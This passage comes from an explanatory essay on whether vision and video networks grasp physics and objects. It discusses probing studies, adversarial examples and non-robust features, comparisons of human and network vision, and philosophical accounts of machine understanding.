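| Best tuned probe on both | 0.889 | 0.428 |

The first two rows show the usual comparison, which suggests that the layer contains more information than the estimate. For balance, that apparent advantage disappears in the third row, where both have equally flexible and carefully tuned probes. The estimate does slightly better, and adding the layer to it gains nothing. To check that the method could have detected a gain, Ghorbani added a weak artificial signal to the layer, worth only 0.005, and the tuned probe found it.

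The fall rate of jumps was an exception. Adding the layer raised the score by 0.077, and this gain held up under several checks. It shrank to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and to less than 0.02 by 60%, as the estimate improved. In a generator with a different design, the gain was only 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repetitions. For a short time during denoising, some activations contain usable information about a fall that the model's visible estimate lacks.

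This work cannot refute the claim about Wan, because it comes from one independent researcher and its models produce moving skeletons, not video. But it shows that the claim needs a comparison between the activations and the generator's own estimate at the same step. Esmati and colleagues compared the activations with the compressed input instead.

### Disrupting the layers

Around the layers of V-JEPA 2 where probes can first detect plausibility, Joseph and colleagues also found attention heads that draw mostly on patches nearby in space and time. They suppressed this local attention and ran their probes again.

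| Condition | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible (%) | ImageNet categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby positions suppressed | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby moments suppressed | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, over a smaller range | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The ImageNet score barely changed, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. The network needs local attention to make information about motion and plausibility available, but not to recognise what a picture shows. However, these scores come from probes, which don't test whether the network uses that information. One way to test this would be to measure whether V-JEPA 2's own surprise at impossible clips also disappears.

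The same limit applies to their steering experiment, which changed the direction of motion that a probe read from one layer, not a prediction about where the ball would go. Altering the activations along dozens of directions at once brought the probe's reading to within half a degree of the target, while altering a single direction left it more than 80 degrees off. This shows how the network spreads the information across its activations.

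Joseph and colleagues also argue that V-JEPA 2 does not work like a physics engine, a program that stores an object's speed and direction and uses them for every calculation. Their main evidence is that the activations for direction hardly overlap with those for plausibility. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because impossible events are no more likely for balls that roll left than for balls that roll right. Even a real physics engine would therefore have to store plausibility separately from direction, though it could still have used direction to work out plausibility.

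Esmati and colleagues added random noise to one block of Wan at a time while it regenerated 180 possible scenes. They then ran each new clip backwards and used their probes to score its plausibility. Scores were lowest when the noise was in the early blocks, especially the third to fifth, although plausibility was easiest to read from the 22nd block. They suggest that physical structure forms early and becomes readable later.

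A simpler explanation is that errors in an early block have more layers to spread through. A probe could also classify a badly damaged clip as impossible for reasons unrelated to physics. An intervention that made a ball vanish and left the rest of the scene intact would be much better evidence. Bau and colleagues did this with trees in images of churches by intervening on the tree units.

### Encoding an impossible event and generating it

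Even if a video generator's activations differ reliably between clips in which a ball is still there behind a screen and clips in which it vanishes, the generator could still make balls vanish in its own videos.

To remove noise from a clip, the network has to infer what the clip shows, including a ball that is no longer there. The training objective rewards it for doing this accurately, not for avoiding such clips, and videos from the internet contain cuts, cartoons and special effects in which objects do disappear. The label "impossible" comes from the researchers who trained the probe. In the generator, the same activations may only record an abrupt change, which no later layer needs to correct.

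Timing could be another reason. In Stable Diffusion, late edits no longer moved an object, even though its position was easiest to read by then. If a video generator settles on the wrong path for a ball early, its later activations may clearly show the mistake when it is too late to change the result. Nobody has yet demonstrated this for physical errors in video.

In Ghorbani's motion generators, mistakes were visible early and stayed. The most common physical failure was a body hovering several centimetres above the floor without falling. If the model's estimate already showed this a fifth of the way through generation, the finished motion also floated in about 80% of cases. Prompts about walking on a balance beam produced floating almost every time, because the model generates the walker but not the beam. The body's movement may be quite accurate, and is impossible only because there is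 nothing underneath.

Esmati and colleagues read plausibility from benchmark clips but cite other studies for the generators' failures, so the two kinds of evidence come from different clips. To show that a model has information it fails to use, researchers would need to find it generating an impossible event while its own activations indicate that the event is impossible.

### Measured forces

Whether a clip is possible is a yes-or-no question, which a model can often answer without estimating any physical quantity. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on the quantities themselves. They placed scanned objects in three-dimensional reconstructions of real places and simulated them falling, colliding and deforming. The resulting 11,000 clips include the force on every visible point.

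The researchers first gave 56 models that take both pictures and text multiple-choice questions about the clips. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, and most of the largest models in each family scored between 25% and 35%. The models named materials correctly 42.6% of the time, but scored between 23.6% and 34.0% on properties such as density. When the researchers covered the object a question was about, 12 of 31 models did better, which suggests that they answered partly from the wording.

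One experiment used ten frozen image networks, including DINO and CLIP. The researchers trained a small decoder on each one to predict the force of gravity on an object, using only clips with Earth's gravity (9.81 m/s²). They then tested the decoders on clips where gravity ranged from a tenth of that to about double. The decoders still got the direction right, but their errors in the strength of the force roughly doubled for most networks. For DINO, the error rose from 14.9 to 33.3.

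It looks as if the network learned only the case of Earth's gravity, although the problem may be in the decoders. On Earth, the force of gravity on an object is its mass multiplied by 9.81, so a decoder trained only on Earth's gravity can succeed by estimating mass from appearance. It does not need information about how fast objects fall, even if the frozen network provides it. Training the decoder on several strengths of gravity and testing it on others would separate the two explanations. *NewtPhys* did not include V-JEPA or any video generator in this experiment, so it does not settle the dispute about them.

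### A law or a catalogue of cases

A model that has learned a physical law and one that has memorised cases give different answers mainly outside the training range, as with an intended rule and a shortcut. If a video model has trained only on balls rolling at 1 to 2 metres per second, and a new clip starts with a ball rolling at 4 metres per second, a model that has learned the law will predict that the ball is 4 metres away after a second, while one that copies its nearest case will slow the ball down and place it about 2 metres away.

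By that standard, Kang and colleagues' generators had a catalogue, or at best a rule that held only within their training range. For large generators, part of the necessary evidence already exists. Esmati and colleagues took flying balls from Kang's simulator and predicted each ball's starting position almost perfectly from the activations of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX, with an R² of at least 0.99. For the starting speed, R² was between 0.88 and 0.99. But a network can measure a ball's speed without having learned how balls move, and we don't yet know whether these generators use the speed to work out where the ball goes next.

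An experiment could answer this by combining the methods that now give conflicting results. Researchers would train a generator on a known range of speeds, colours and shapes, find the activations that encode an object's speed, and change them by a chosen amount. If the generator has learned a law of motion, raising the encoded speed by 50% should make a ball travel 50% farther in the same time. The result should be the same for a red ball and a blue square, and at speeds that never occurred in training. If the ball instead moves at a speed from the training data, or its colour affects its motion, the generator is relying on stored cases.

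BabyZWM's test on shifted patches is similar to this experiment but simpler, and it changes the input and does not compare the result with an equation. Veo 3.1's better results on photorealistic scenes suggest that it relies on similar cases from its training, but they aren't conclusive because outsiders can't tell when a test falls outside the model's training range.

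## Must a network see as people do?

Researchers can test a video model against physics, because an equation gives the position of a rolling ball after one second. No equation defines what a dog looks like, so the usual standard for object recognition is people's answers. When a network makes a mistake that no person would make, it can seem that the network never grasped what it was classifying.

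Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a network fail. In a well-known case, a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but classified it as a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) writes in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that early researchers compared such networks to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts that looks real only from the planned route.

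The argument behind this comparison is that someone who grasps what a panda is will give the same answer as long as the panda looks the same, so a network whose answer changes has not grasped it. This assumes that people can see everything in a photograph that makes "panda" the right answer.

### How a tiny change flips an answer

To create an adversarial example, a program searches for an altered image x′ with the lowest possible loss L for a wrong category t:

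x′ = argmin L(x′, t), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the altered image close to the original x. The search uses gradients, as training does, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) sets ε to 0.5 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each of which consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If the program spreads the change evenly, each number moves by about 0.009, or roughly two brightness levels out of 256.

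Such small changes can matter because they add up. Suppose the score for a category were just the sum of the 3,072 numbers, each multiplied by +1 or −1. If every change pushes the score the same way, the score shifts by about 28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only 0.5. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why calculated noise can do far more damage than random noise.

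### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether the patterns that these changes exploit also occur in ordinary photographs. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a classifier in the usual way.
2. They altered every training image slightly, so that this classifier assigned it to a chosen target category. A picture might still look like a frog to a person, while the classifier's answer was "horse".
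3. They labelled each altered image with its target category and trained a new network on these images alone.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their true labels.

In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other they used the next category on the list, so every frog was labelled "horse" and every horse "ship". They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs of animals, sorted into nine groups.

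| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on nine animal groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with true labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with the next category as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

To a person, the labels in the second row look as random as those that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used to test memorisation. But this network scored 63.3% on new CIFAR-10 images, while theirs stayed at chance (10%). The animal results are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories involved, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test set covers the categories equally.

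The last row is the most surprising because the visible content there also predicts the training label. A network that had learned only from what people can see would classify ordinary frogs as horses. On CIFAR-10, the network gave this shifted answer for 16.2% of the test images and the true answer for 43.7%. It relied more on the invisible patterns, even though it could have used the visible content.

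As a control, the researchers made the alterations with a classifier they had trained to resist such attacks. The new network then gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the true one 5.8%. So the original result depends on the patterns that ordinary classifiers use, and relabelling the images isn't enough to produce it.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. A feature f is any number that one can calculate from an image. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

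E[y · f(x)] > 0 and E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

Some features point to the right category on average in ordinary images, but a small change chosen to mislead the network can make them point to the wrong one. Ordinary training favours features that predict the category, whether or not they withstand such changes. Different networks can learn the same features from similar photographs, which helps explain why an alteration calculated for one network often causes errors in others.

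Buckner reports Eric Wallace's objection that the new network had learned indirectly from the first one, which had been trained on correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the information. Their reply seems right, because the new network also succeeds on unaltered photographs, so those must contain the patterns too.

The panda argument therefore fails in its simple form. A network that changes its answer may be responding to usually reliable evidence that someone has tampered with. People rely on other evidence, which the tampering leaves intact.

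### Artefacts and real features

A pattern that predicts the label could still be a by-product of how the network processes images. Buckner suggests that some non-robust features are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might think the horn itself has changed, but someone who knows the cause can use the shift to estimate the train's speed.

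Buckner's most useful example comes from signal processing. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the total overshoots next to the jump, however many waves they add. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is, but gives the wrong value there. It might help a doctor measure heart rate, but could cause a serious error if someone is reading the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker. If "artefact" means an unwanted pattern, whether a pattern is an artefact depends on what the measurement is for.

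Other patterns may be real features that people cannot perceive. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a bird's plumage may have markings that other birds see easily but we cannot.

Buckner recommends telling the two apart by analysing the same data with several methods, since a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to come from any one method. Li, Wang and colleagues ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They built images that kept only the features a label-trained classifier used, then trained other kinds of network on them. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a new label-trained network reached 64.5% of its normal accuracy with non-robust features, but a diffusion model reached only 14.1% of its own. With features from an attack-resistant classifier, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

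Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts tied to one training method. However, the test puts these features at a disadvantage, because the images that carry them look like noise, and a model that learns to restore images can learn little from noise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a more mixed account, in which some non-robust features are entangled with meaningful patterns and others are accidents of the dataset.

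Buckner's point about purpose also applies to medical images. The metal token that appears in a hospital's X-rays is a reliable clue for sorting an archive by hospital, but relying on it to diagnose pneumonia at a different hospital is dangerous.

### What good predictions can hide

Psychologists also ask whether networks see as people do because a network that did could serve as a model of human vision. In *What Computer Vision Models Reveal About Human Brains* (McDonough, 2024), the Harvard psychologist Talia Konkle says that networks designed only to name objects turned out to predict brain responses. Networks trained without labels match the brain equally well. Konkle takes this as proof that people could learn categories without knowing in advance that categories exist, although she accepts that the brain is vastly more complex than these models.

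In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) dispute the common view that networks are the best models of biological vision. That view rests largely on the networks' accuracy with photographs and on how well they predict people's errors and brain activity. But a network can make good predictions from the wrong features, because many features occur together in ordinary photographs. In the example of cows and camels, the rule that used only the ground would usually match people's answers until someone swapped the backgrounds.

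*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* therefore asks theorists to explain the results of controlled experiments, which change a chosen factor to test a hypothesis, instead of competing for the best predictions. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the philosophy-of-statistics blog Error Statistics, describes one such experiment. A network seemed to classify objects as well as people did until researchers swapped the upper and lower parts of the objects without changing the parts themselves. People then changed their answers, but the network did not. The post also quotes researchers who blame peer review for rewarding studies that highlight similarities between networks and people.

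The published replies to Bowers and colleagues disagree about whether networks are becoming more like people. Wichmann et al. (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that current networks fail many psychological tests, including tests of how people group shapes into wholes. But they expect many of these limits to disappear, just as some newer networks no longer prefer texture over shape. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that networks' strategies are moving further from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. Both could be right, since a network might come to prefer shape but still rely on different parts of it than people do.

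Slagter (2023) looks for the cause of the differences between human and network vision in how networks learn. Human perception is active and guided by expectations, while developers usually train networks by feeding them images. This could plausibly explain the differences, but it doesn't establish which of them matter.

### Fair comparisons

A network can also fail a test because the test is flawed. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguistic distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in a given situation. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the correct form. Firestone argues that researchers should allow for such limits on performance in both humans and networks before concluding that a network lacks an ability, and he gives examples of three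 ways to do so.

One way to make a network see more as people do is to give it some of the limits of human vision. Networks receive exact pixel values, but people view a picture on a screen through imperfect eyes, and some adversarial changes are too small for a screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues put a simplified model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. To turn a cat into a "dog", the program now had to add features that also looked doglike to people. People who saw the result briefly also classified it as a dog.

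Researchers can also give people the network's limits, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels. Under this limit, a network confidently gives labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that look meaningless to people. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers challenged this conclusion in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, but the paper's reviewers pointed out that agreement was still above chance in the new analysis. Even so, people who choose "crossword puzzle" as the best label on a list may not believe that the picture shows one.

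Comparing people and networks fairly sometimes requires different test images for each. People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a certain size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same crops. This difference seemed fundamental, but researchers had selected those crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected crops by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

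Allowances like these could excuse any failure unless researchers can identify the limit and remove it. Firestone gives an example of a failure that blurry eyesight and restricted labels cannot explain. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all performed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Even ducklings can learn similar tasks. The result is strong evidence about those networks, but not about every later design.

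*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, another paper by Buckner, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability. People misjudge pictures too, especially when they see them only briefly.

### How people and networks group objects

Researchers can compare people and networks using similarity judgements, which have no right or wrong answers. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. For a network, researchers take the activations z for each pair of pictures, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products, zᵢ·zⱼ. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

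Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects and 20 million choices from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. They searched for a small set of properties, or dimensions, that would predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

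The totals are similar, but the kinds of dimensions differ. Two raters judged that most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being food, while many of the network's concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or combined appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency. Direct comparison revealed substantial differences between the human and network dimensions, even though the network's looked sensible in heat maps and generated pictures. Experience may explain part of the gap, because people know what objects are for and the network was trained only on pictures and category labels.

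Making networks bigger does not seem to close the gap. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect. A linear transformation of the activations improved agreement substantially, even on judgements from other datasets, so much of the necessary information was already in the networks, arranged differently.

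Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried to change that arrangement. They adjusted a large vision model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, used it to pick the odd one out in many sets of three ImageNet pictures, and tuned other networks on the results. They then compared these networks' choices with the majority choice of a new group of people, a test on which guessing would score 33%.

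| What the three pictures require | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing very different things | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Finding subtle differences within a category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Finding the boundary of a category | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Before tuning, the weakest network was barely above chance at comparing very different things. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. After tuning, it placed lizards closer to other animals. The tuned networks can score higher than the rate at which people agree with one another, because a majority choice is more consistent than any one person's.

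Tuning also helped with tasks that did not involve imitating people. When the networks had to learn each category from a single example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The earlier arrangement was therefore less useful in practice as well as less like people's. Some of the gain may come from the large model that supplied the labels rather than from the human judgements behind them.

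### Which differences count against a network

A difference from human vision is evidence against a claim about a network only if the claim rules out that difference. An adversarial panda refutes the claim that a network recognises pandas solely by what people can see, but the network may still have learned patterns that distinguish pandas from gibbons in ordinary photographs. Similarly, a network that groups lizards with plants may have learned a great deal about their colours and textures, but it has not organised pictures by kinds of living thing.

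The swapped parts are more damaging, because a network that had learned to classify objects by how their parts fit together should respond when the arrangement changes. The same-or-different failure is equally relevant to any claim that those networks had learned to compare shapes. In both cases, the changed property is what the network is supposed to have learned, and people can see it clearly.

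A researcher could test DINO's outlines in a similar way, by trying to calculate a change to a photograph that people can't see but that moves the network's attention from the dog to the grass. If this worked, the attention map would depend on more than the visible dog, and DINO would not have a stable way of separating objects from backgrounds. It could still have learned cues that locate dogs in ordinary photographs, which is the weaker claim that the existing mask scores support.

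## What does it mean to say that a network has figured something out?

Claiming that DINO has learned cues for locating dogs is different from claiming that it has figured out which parts of a picture belong to the dog. Researchers also talk about networks figuring things out. Kenneth Li, who helped train Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, told Scientific American that "trying to figure out the rule behind it is the best way to compress" a large number of game records.

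Saying that a network has figured something out can mean either that training produced weights that work, or that the trained network, whose weights no longer change, computed the answer to a new case. It also implies that the success was not luck and that it came from a structure inside the network that fits the problem. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

### A maze and an outlined dog

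There are 557,568,000 mazes on a grid of 5 by 5 squares in which exactly one route connects any two squares and the start and finish are in opposite corners. A table of their solutions would take up about 3.3 gigabytes, so a phone could store it, and a program that looked up its answers there would never fail. But the program would not work anything out when given a maze, because whoever filled in the table had already solved it.

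Another program follows the corridors and picks a direction at random at each fork. If the route has three forks with two branches each, this program solves one maze in eight. With ten attempts and a checker that picks out a correct one, it solves 74%. Veo 3 solved a similar share, 78%, with ten attempts, although it also had to avoid crossing walls, while the guessing program is built to stay in the corridors.

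A better program marks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the finish. It works out the route when it runs, using a procedure suited to the problem, but a programmer figured out that procedure. A trained network could work like any of these programs internally. If training produced weights that carry out something like the step-by-step procedure, and the network used them to solve a new maze, "figured out" would be true in both senses.

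The outlined dog shows that reliable success can come from the wrong structure. If a program marks a disc in the middle of every photograph, the disc will overlap with most centred dogs, including those in new photographs, but its position does not depend on the dog. If someone crops the photograph so that the dog is in a corner, the disc stays in the middle. To say that DINO has figured out where the dog is, we need evidence that its map depends on the dog and would move with it.

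Language models provide a clearer case of a network computing an answer during use. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT a program that calculates the 83rd Fibonacci number, and the model worked out the correct result. When he asked for the number directly, the model got it wrong, so the answer was probably not stored in a form that the direct question could retrieve. Other researchers confirmed the ability but found that the model failed on more complex calculations.

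It also matters which system is said to have figured something out. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), recommend turning vague claims into the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a specified system and T is what it is supposed to understand. S might be a trained network alone, a network with access to tools, or several systems combined. When a language model rewrites Veo 3's instructions and a checker selects the best of ten routes, the successful system includes the language model, Veo 3 and the checker.

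### Is the right behaviour enough?

On the simplest view, a system understands something if it behaves as a system that understands it would. The best argument for this is that we judge other people by their behaviour without examining their brains. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block agrees that if we met Martians who behaved just like us, it would be chauvinistic to deny their intelligence merely because their minds worked differently. But he argues that the right behaviour is not always enough for intelligence, by which he means thought or reason.

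Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time the person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints its next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply.

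He extends the argument to vision by supposing that Martian eyes work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of a given length, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. A robot with this list could act as intelligently as a person in every situation without any intelligence of its own.

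Nobody could build these machines. Block estimates that the conversation machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. A vision machine would need even more, since a picture of just 100 by 100 dots has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. His argument does defeat the definition, but the size of the table still matters for real networks. If a network does well on far more kinds of picture than it could store, it must be doing something other than looking up whole pictures, though it might still be combining stored patches.

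*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the argument itself, claiming that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. The maze table is a hard case for this reply because its behaviour on 5 by 5 mazes is perfect. A defender of the reply could point out that the table is useless for a 6 by 6 maze. There are about 6 × 10⁴² mazes at 10 by 10, far too many to store. Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence of what is inside a system, but only if the tests cover more cases than a table could.

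### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that competence does not depend on comprehension and usually comes first. Termites build elaborate mounds, but no termite has a plan of one. There are good reasons for the mound's design, but evolution arrived at it without representing those reasons. Similarly, DINO's attention to the dog's patches probably lowers the training loss, but neither the training process nor the network has to represent that reason.

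Dennett also held that comprehension is built out of competences and comes in degrees. His best argument is that minds evolved gradually from processes that understood nothing, so there was no moment when understanding appeared. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether DINO really understands what a dog is, beyond everything it can do with pictures of dogs.

The main difficulty is saying what increases as comprehension grows. If it were only the number of correct answers, adding entries to Block's table would increase the machine's comprehension. A follower of Dennett could reply that a real system has limited memory and can extend its competence only by reusing what it already has. How widely a system reuses the same structure would then be a better measure of its comprehension than its score. For example, a network that uses one way of separating dogs from grass to outline them, track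 them and judge their distance would understand more than one with a separate trick for each task.

### The Chinese Room and the camera

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the person follows the instructions to produce suitable replies. The person appears to understand Chinese but is only matching shapes. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program manipulates symbols by their form, not their meaning.

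The robot reply to this argument is that the room lacks understanding because it is isolated from the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera would only supply more symbols. The person in the room could process them and send out signals to move the arms without knowing where the symbols came from or what the signals did.

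This answer applies to image models, which receive every photograph as a list of numbers. A person with a pencil could calculate the output of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' base vision transformer. It would take about 17 billion multiplications, or over 500 years at one per second, and the person would not need to know that the numbers came from a picture of a dog.

Searle's critics replied that the understanding would belong to the whole system, not to the person carrying out the steps. Searle responded that the person could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Dennett thought the story persuades people mainly because they imagine a much simpler program than the one it requires. He had a point, since picturing someone with a pencil is little help in judging whether a calculation of 17 billion steps could amount to understanding.

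Training on images gives a network a more direct causal link to the things it represents than training on text does. Light reflected from a dog determines the pixels of a photograph, whereas the word "dog" reaches a language model only because somebody chose to write it. Some accounts of understanding require a causal history of this kind, a requirement that Chen, Grimm and colleagues call etiology-based. A network trained on photographs meets it better than one trained only on text. But the causal link runs only from dogs to DINO, which does not act on dogs and is not affected by the consequences of mistaking one for a cat.

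Images therefore weaken the objection that a model has no connection to the world. Searle's objection still applies, because he would deny that any system understands if it merely runs a program, whatever its input.

### What would happen if things were different?

Several philosophers, including Alison Hills, Stephen Grimm and Henk de Regt, connect understanding with what a person can do. Someone who understands why a bridge collapsed can work out whether thicker cables would have saved it, while someone who has only memorised the explanation may not be able to. James Woodward describes this skill as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

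Chen, Grimm and colleagues illustrate the issue with two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up recorded distances and is right 83% of the time. The other uses the formula

d = ½gt²

where g is the strength of gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and is right only 76% of the time. If test scores are what counts, the table wins. But the formula contains the relationship between time and distance, so it can also answer for times that nobody recorded. If a user changes g from 9.81 to the Moon's 1.62, the distance fallen in two seconds drops from 19.6 metres to 3.2. The table has no entry for the Moon.

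The best argument for the ability view is that it distinguishes understanding from memorised answers in a way researchers can test. They can open a wall in a maze and see whether a model's route changes, or start a ball at a higher speed and check where the model predicts it will be. The shifted-patch test on BabyZWM is a modest example.

Block's machine is a problem here too, because its table answers many what-if questions correctly. Opening one wall of a 5 by 5 maze creates a loop, and closing another passage on that loop produces a different maze that is also in the table. One could require correct answers to a wider range of questions, or add a condition about the inside of the system, as many philosophers do when they describe understanding as a grasp of how things depend on each other. Chen, Grimm and colleagues don't choose between accounts based on abilities and accounts based on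 internal models, and they allow for combinations. A combination seems the most useful for vision research because benchmarks may not reveal what a network lacks, and a structure that researchers find inside it may play no part in its answers.

### Concepts, states of the world and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose such a combination. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model connects.

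The first level is having a concept, which connects the many ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore carries information and also affects what the model does.

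At the second level, a model connects concepts into facts and keeps track of how those facts change. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. It predicted legal moves even in games with an opening that its developers had withheld from training. An Othello board is hard to track because one move can flip many pieces, but researchers could still use probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. When they changed the activations so that a black piece counted as white, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

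The third level is grasping a principle that unifies many facts. The example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised the training examples, and only after about 10,000 passes through them did it also solve new ones. By examining the weights, researchers found that the network had come to treat each number as an angle on a circle. It combined two numbers a and b using the rule

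cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113

and gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right one. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so the network added up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer was high on all five. To check this account, the researchers switched off the parts of the network that carried out the rule, and separately all the other parts. That let them measure how much the network relied on the rule and how much on memory at each stage of training.

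### The three levels in vision

Beckmann and Queloz built their account for language models, and their paper does not apply the levels to vision research, though Beckmann has written separately about understanding in video generators. The levels can still be used to sort the findings from vision, although some fit only loosely.

| Level | Closest evidence from vision | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Having a concept | CLIP's unit for Spider-Man, and the tree units in an image generator | The first result shows what activates the unit, and the second what the units do |
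| Tracking the state of the world | Object positions inside Stable Diffusion, which researchers could change | The positions belong to a picture the model is making, not to a scene it is observing |
| Grasping a principle | Small diffusion models that combine colour, shape and size in new ways | Researchers have not traced a general procedure in the weights |

The evidence for concepts is the strongest, but no single set of experiments meets the standard of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The Spider-Man unit responds to its subject in several forms, much as the bridge feature does, and the tree units clearly affect the generator's pictures. To show that a vision model has a concept in this sense, researchers would need both kinds of evidence for the same units. The monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet falls short because it missed so many butterflies.

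The best test of the second level would be to repeat the Othello experiment with a hidden ball. V-JEPA's prediction error rises when a ball fails to reappear from behind a screen, which suggests that something in the model keeps track of it. Researchers could look for activations that encode the hidden ball's position, change them to encode a position behind a different screen, and see whether the model then predicts that the ball will reappear there. Joseph and colleagues changed only what a probe read about an object's motion, so their result does not meet this standard.

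Evidence that networks have learned principles is weak. The video generators that Kang and colleagues trained failed outside their training range, where a principle should still have worked. The Decoder describes a test of 11 newer video generators in which the commercial systems scored roughly twice as high as the open ones on reasoning. Even so, Veo 3.1 animated a double row of falling dominoes implausibly, and Seedance 2.0 showed the wrong mechanism for a robot gripper. Such failures do not prove that a model has learned no principle, because it may have learned one and failed to use it.

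### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz think that even a model that has learned a genuine principle usually relies on other mechanisms too. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is about 92, while others work out the final digits, and together they produce 95. In logic problems, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are believable can override it. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other.

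This description also fits the older image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, which recognised some horses by a copyright tag and others by the horse and rider. Whether it had figured out what a horse looks like depends on the picture. The same could be true of a large network, and an average score would not show this.

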